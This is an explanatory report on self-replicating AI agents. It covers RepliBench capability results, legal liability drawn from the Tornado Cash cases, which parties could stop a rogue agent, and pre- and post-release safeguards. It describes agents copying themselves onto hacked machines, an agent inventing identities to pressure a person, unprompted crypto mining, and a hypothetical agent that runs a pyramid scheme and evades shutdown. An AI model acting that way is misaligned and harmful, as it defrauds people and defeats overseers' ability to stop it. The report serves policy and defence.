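The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has a set of tests called RepliBench for the skills an agent would need to spread. The tests include simplified versions of passing an identity check at a financial company, buying computing from a cloud provider, copying a model onto a new machine and keeping it running there.

Models have improved quickly, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at getting money and computing power, and weaker at copying themselves onto a machine and staying there.

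This casts some doubt on Allen and colleagues' suggestion that identity checks are the main obstacle. If they were, the models would probably struggle most with the early steps. But a model that passes a simplified check may not satisfy a real bank, and the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

An agent with a high average success rate can still fail often when it has to complete several steps in a row. If it has a 60% chance of success at each of four steps, its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or 13%. Allowing up to three attempts at each step would raise that to 77%. But retries cost money, and a failed identity check or suspicious login might get the account closed before the next attempt.

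In their October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues examined 19 studies and found only two on autonomous replication, one weakly supporting the claim that models can do it and the other weakly against. They therefore rated autonomous replication "speculative". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is, and the studies covered models only up to mid-2025.

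Newer models are considerably more capable, so the RepliBench scores are better read as a minimum for what current models can do. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that models had completed the whole process of copying themselves in controlled tests. By then, METR estimated that the length of task agents could complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, agents in December 2026 could complete tasks sixteen times as long as in the summer of 2025.

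Evidence that models can copy themselves onto machines they break into also doesn't show that they can support themselves, because an intruder doesn't have to pay rent or prove its identity.

As of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. But models have since taken other steps, without being asked, that could help an agent spread. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes an agent in one of the institute's tests that invented online identities to pressure a real person. Researchers connected to Alibaba have also reported that an agent began mining cryptocurrency during training.

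More realistic tests would settle some of these questions but would also be more dangerous. A full test would give an agent money and an internet connection, let it copy itself onto machines the researchers didn't control, and see whether anyone could remove it. Uuk and colleagues warn that for the most dangerous abilities, responsible researchers may never be able to run tests that closely match the real world.

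## Who answers for an agent without an operator, and who could stop it

If an agent escaped during such a test, the authorities would at least know who had released it. Wu finds that existing rules can assign responsibility when a company deploys an agent, but that nobody has settled who is responsible when an anonymous developer releases one on decentralized infrastructure. Finding the person responsible may not help stop the agent, because that person may have no way to switch it off, and a host that could do so may have done nothing wrong.

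### Users, exchangers and administrators

US financial regulation depends on identifying a person who handles other people's money. In its guidance on virtual currency, FinCEN (2013) defines a user as a person who obtains the currency to buy goods or services. An exchanger swaps it for other money as a business. An administrator issues it as a business and has the authority to withdraw it from circulation. Exchangers and administrators generally have to register as money transmitters, keep records and report to the government.

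The translation agent spends its own earnings, so whoever runs it appears to be a user, and users have none of these duties. If it began accepting stablecoins from one customer and passing them on to another, that would probably be money transmission. But FinCEN's definitions all refer to "a person", and software isn't one, so regulators would still need to find a person who was running the agent as a business.

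In 2019 FinCEN issued further guidance that treats mixing services as money transmitters. A mixer pools many people's coins so that outsiders can't easily tell whose went where. The guidance distinguishes between running such a service and merely supplying software for one, which is hard to apply to a smart contract that runs by itself. Allen and colleagues identify the 2019 guidance as the legal basis for prosecuting one of the people behind the mixer Tornado Cash.

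### What the Tornado Cash cases decided

Tornado Cash lets people deposit cryptocurrency from one address and withdraw it to another, which hides the link between the addresses. Two of its three founders, Roman Storm and Alexey Pertsev, have stood trial.

In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade US sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge has set a 26 April 2027 retrial on those two charges, which carry up to 40 years in prison. Storm has asked the judge to acquit him, but she had not ruled when she chose the date in August 2026. He also awaits sentencing on the first charge, which carries up to five years.

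Allen and colleagues explain that the case against him is based on keeping the service going, which prosecutors regard as running a business, and not on having written contracts that nobody can change. The conviction therefore does not establish that publishing such code is itself a crime.

The Dutch court that tried Pertsev went further. According to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), it sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering. The court found that Tornado Cash had laundered at least $1.2 billion in ether from 36 thefts. Pertsev argued that users were responsible for any abuse and that the software's design made it impossible for him to prevent it. The court replied that he and his co-founders had chosen that design, and that he should have built in the power to act against abuse if he had wanted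 it. It also found that he had discussed the thefts in chat groups and kept improving the service until his arrest in August 2022.

Pertsev has appealed. When a panel discussed his case in 2026, the court had not announced a hearing date, though the panel's moderator hoped it would be in 2027. In DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), an account of the discussion by a group that campaigns for decentralised finance, his lawyer Judith de Boer compares the judgment to blaming a carmaker for a getaway car. The comparison is weak because a carmaker doesn't usually know about the robberies and keep improving the car for them. De Boer makes a better argument when she asks whether a developer should be responsible "in eternity" for what others do with the contracts, which people still use and nobody can alter. A court could limit responsibility to what the developer did before losing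 control, but then nobody might answer for the harm that followed.

Sanctions against the Tornado Cash contracts themselves failed. According to Crypto Valley Journal, a US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that contracts nobody can change are not "property" that the Treasury may sanction. The Treasury lifted its sanctions the following March.

These decisions give developers conflicting incentives. The sanctions ruling encourages them to give up control of a contract, but the Dutch judgment makes it risky to release something without a way to stop abuse. Storm's conviction suggests that giving up control of the contracts does not protect someone who keeps running the rest of the service. The US position could change, since a bipartisan bill proposed in Congress in February 2026 would protect code developers from prosecution.

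### Creators, funders, hosts and token holders

Neither criminal case involved an AI agent, but under the same reasoning an agent's creator would face the greatest legal risk. A developer would be in much the same position as Pertsev if they sealed an agent's key so that nobody could stop it, learned that it was defrauding people and kept publishing updates. A developer who released the agent and had no further involvement would be harder to prosecute.

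Tornado Cash also did the same thing every time, so its founders could easily foresee how criminals would use it. An agent told to increase its holdings might sell translations or launch a pyramid scheme, so its creator could more plausibly claim not to have expected the crime. That defence would be less useful against a civil negligence claim, particularly if the creator had given the agent money without including an off switch.

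*Agent-to-Agent Finance* treats a person or institution as legally responsible even when software does the work, and calls for evidence that each important step stayed within the instructions that person or institution gave. This approach suits a company's purchasing agent but is harder to apply to a child automaton, whose instructions came from another agent. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator is when an agent funds and runs services by itself. They conclude that it is unclear whom the present rules would apply to if no human directs the agent's payments.

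Someone who funds an agent without knowing of any crime, as Andreessen funded Truth Terminal, is unlikely to be responsible for what it does later. It would be much riskier to top up the wallet of an agent known to be running a fraud, or to accept a share of the proceeds.

Hosts have a stronger defence. Storm's lawyers have pointed to a recent US Supreme Court ruling that the internet provider Cox was not liable for customers who used its service to pirate music. The ruling concerns copyright, so it may not help Storm. But it fits the owner of a rented GPU better, because a host sells a general service to strangers and usually has no part in designing what they run. A host could still be punished for ignoring a court order to shut an agent down, even if it was blameless until then.

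Most people who hold an agent's token have no power over the agent, and some may be its victims. Those who vote on its rules or spending have more control and therefore more responsibility, though a court might struggle to identify thousands of anonymous voters. Prosecutors also have to decide whether to charge those with smaller roles. Storm complains that Chainalysis, a company that helped build the case against him, itself earned fees from Tornado Cash in 2022 as a relayer, a service that helps people withdraw money while keeping their addresses private.

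Some scholars have proposed giving blockchain systems legal personality, and the proposal might extend to agents. A victim could then sue the agent directly, but could recover only what the agent owned. The creator might also use the agent to avoid liability, much as people use shell companies.

Investigators may still find a creator who hides. In September 2026 another US appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran an older mixer called Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges accepted the forensic evidence linking him to the service. But such an investigation can take years, so someone else may have to stop the agent before its creator is found.

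### Six parties that could act against one agent

Suppose an agent has launched a pyramid scheme through an Ethereum contract that accepts ether and pays the agent a share of each deposit. The agent advertises the scheme on X. The agent has $20,000 in USDC and $600 in ether, and it spends $20 a day. Three copies of its program run on machines with different owners. All three use one company's frontier model but can switch to an open-weight model from another supplier. The agent's private key is in sealed hardware, and nobody can find the developer.

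| Party | What it could stop | Time to act | What would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Payments from the $20,000 in USDC | Minutes to hours | The ether, the three copies and the scheme |
| Exchange | Conversion to ordinary money through its own accounts | Immediate, once the money arrives | Payments to anyone who accepts cryptocurrency |
| Compute host | The copy on its machine | Minutes | The other two copies, the money and the scheme |
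| Model developer | All three copies' use of its model | Minutes to hours | Copies that switch models, the money and the scheme |
| Social platform | The agent's account and advertisements | Minutes to hours | The copies, the money and the scheme |
| Ethereum's community | The scheme, and the agent's use of its ether | Weeks | The copies and the USDC |

These times are rough estimates, counted from when the party decides to act. Before that, somebody has to notice the fraud and work out which address, account or machine belongs to the agent. Circle and Tether froze stolen stablecoins within roughly an hour of the October 2026 theft from Binance. But Circle usually waits for a legal order, and a $20,000 balance would attract far less attention.

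A freeze would cut the agent's reserves from 1,030 days of spending to 30, assuming its suppliers accept ether. The agent would still have income, because new deposits also arrive in ether. X could reduce that income by suspending the agent's account, since fewer people would hear about the scheme. If the agent's share of deposits fell to $5 a day, its remaining $600 would last 40 days. The issuer and X could therefore do much more together than either could alone, although the agent might open another account and advertise again.

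An exchange could do little to stop this agent, because the agent can pay its suppliers without one. It might be more useful for finding the developer, since it would probably know the name of anyone who had taken a share of the proceeds and converted it to ordinary money there.

The three hosts can act quickly, but they would have to shut down their copies at almost the same time. On a market like Akash, a program can rent a replacement machine and start it within a few minutes. If the hosts acted one at a time over a day, the remaining copies could replace each one that disappeared. Coordinating a shutdown would be hard for three strangers who may be in different countries.

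The model developer can cut off every copy with a single decision. It may also be the first to notice the fraud, because the agent has to send its model enough information to plan the next step. If cut off, the copies could switch to the open-weight model, but that model might be worse at attracting victims, and its supplier could refuse them too.

Ethereum's community is the only party in the table that could undo the scheme itself, and it has done something similar once. In June 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the thief from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the software on 20 July,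 about five weeks after the theft. A minority refused and kept the old record going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

The DAO reversal is a poor guide to what would happen to an agent. The DAO held a large share of all ether, so many Ethereum users had a personal interest in the outcome, and the thief could not move the money in the meantime. Users did not reverse the $1.5 billion theft from Bybit in 2025, so they are very unlikely to do so for a small pyramid scheme.

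If the other five parties all acted on the same day, they could probably stop this agent without finding its developer. Its ether might then be stuck because no running program could use its key. But the contract would remain on Ethereum, and anyone who found an old advertisement could still send it money.

### Safeguards before and after release

Marino and Juels propose that developers test agents beforehand for a tendency to create fraudulent contracts or hide payments, and test whether agents without access to cryptocurrency can learn to use it unprompted. Such tests could catch an agent that turns to fraud because nobody told it not to, but not a person who intends the fraud. They may also miss harm that depends on how somebody later sets up the agent. For example, a model that behaves well as a translator might behave differently when given a wallet, a survival rule and an instruction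 to earn enough to cover its running costs.

They also suggest off switches for contracts that agents create. A switch would have stopped the pyramid scheme from taking deposits after the agent was gone, which none of the first five parties in the table could do. But someone has to add it before the contract goes onto the blockchain, and an agent planning a fraud has no reason to. Companies that supply agents with tools for creating contracts could add a switch automatically. This would cover careless developers and agents that use the standard tools, though Marino and Juels acknowledge that an agent might write its own.

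They also suggest making some transactions reversible. This would help an agent that had sent money to the wrong address. It would also leave hosts unsure of keeping their rent until the reversal period had passed, so they might refuse to rent to agents or ask for larger deposits.

Since a bad reputation comes too late to prevent harm, Allen and colleagues prefer limits that work while the agent is running. Besides spending caps, they describe circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions if it suddenly spends much faster than usual. A circuit breaker could have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens, because the agent, which normally gave away a few hundred dollars' worth at a time, suddenly sent its entire holding. It would not stop an agent that cheated people steadily in small amounts.

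Monitoring might find such an agent. Marino and Juels want wallet companies and exchanges to use their existing fraud-detection systems to look for patterns that distinguish agents from people. But harmful agents are probably rare, which makes false alarms a problem. Suppose that one address in a thousand belongs to a harmful agent, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million addresses, it would flag 900 that belong to harmful agents and 9,990 that don't. Since more than nine out of ten flagged addresses would be innocent, a flag would justify an investigation but not automatically freezing someone's money.

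A model that judges whether to release a contract's reward is prone to similar errors. Allen and colleagues point out that a model given only a question about a red balloon cannot detect that the answer will trigger payment for vandalism. Giving it the contract's code would help, but the model would still refuse some honest requests and approve some criminal ones.

The last proposal is to require proof that a person has approved an unusual payment, for example through a face or fingerprint scan in an app. Marino and Juels suggest that platforms able to freeze funds, such as stablecoin issuers, could demand this. It would hinder an agent with no operator, because there might be nobody to approve the payment. But the agent could persuade or pay someone to do it, and people who receive many requests may stop reading them. The check would also miss payments that look ordinary, such as $20 a day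 for servers.

These safeguards work best when developers want their agents to be safe. A developer who wants an agent that nobody can stop will leave out the caps and switches, so outsiders would have to rely on monitoring and on companies willing to cut the agent off.

### The burden on lawful users

Controls on open networks also affect people who have nothing to do with agents. At the panel on Pertsev's case, Bota Jardemalie, a human rights lawyer who received political asylum after Kazakhstan pursued her, said financial privacy tools protect activists. She said authoritarian governments use Western financial standards to build a "digital prison" around civil society. A system designed to find rogue agents could easily flag an activist who receives donations through a mixer, at odd hours and from many countries.

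Lawful users of Tornado Cash also have some reason to fear prosecution. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that a prosecutor at Storm's hearing implied that anyone whose money had mixed with criminal funds there might be liable too. The remark was not a ruling, but it could deter people who had done nothing wrong.

The Dutch court viewed the same facts differently. It held that Tornado Cash was not a legitimate tool that criminals happened to abuse, because it combined the greatest possible anonymity with almost no means of investigation. That is a reason to require some safeguards from a service that hides money on a large scale, but a much weaker reason to require them of every wallet.

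Marino and Juels partly accept the objection. They warn against excessive controls and want to apply their own carefully to agents, so that the blockchain community will support those controls. But an agent's address looks like anyone else's, so a rule for agents alone would be hard to enforce unless everyone else proved that they were human. Requiring that proof would take away the privacy that Jardemalie wants to protect.

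A control burdens ordinary users less if it applies to something only agents use. A company that sells tools for building agents can add off switches to the contracts those agents create, and a model developer can look for fraud among the agents that call its model. Neither measure requires anything from a person who sends bitcoin to a friend.
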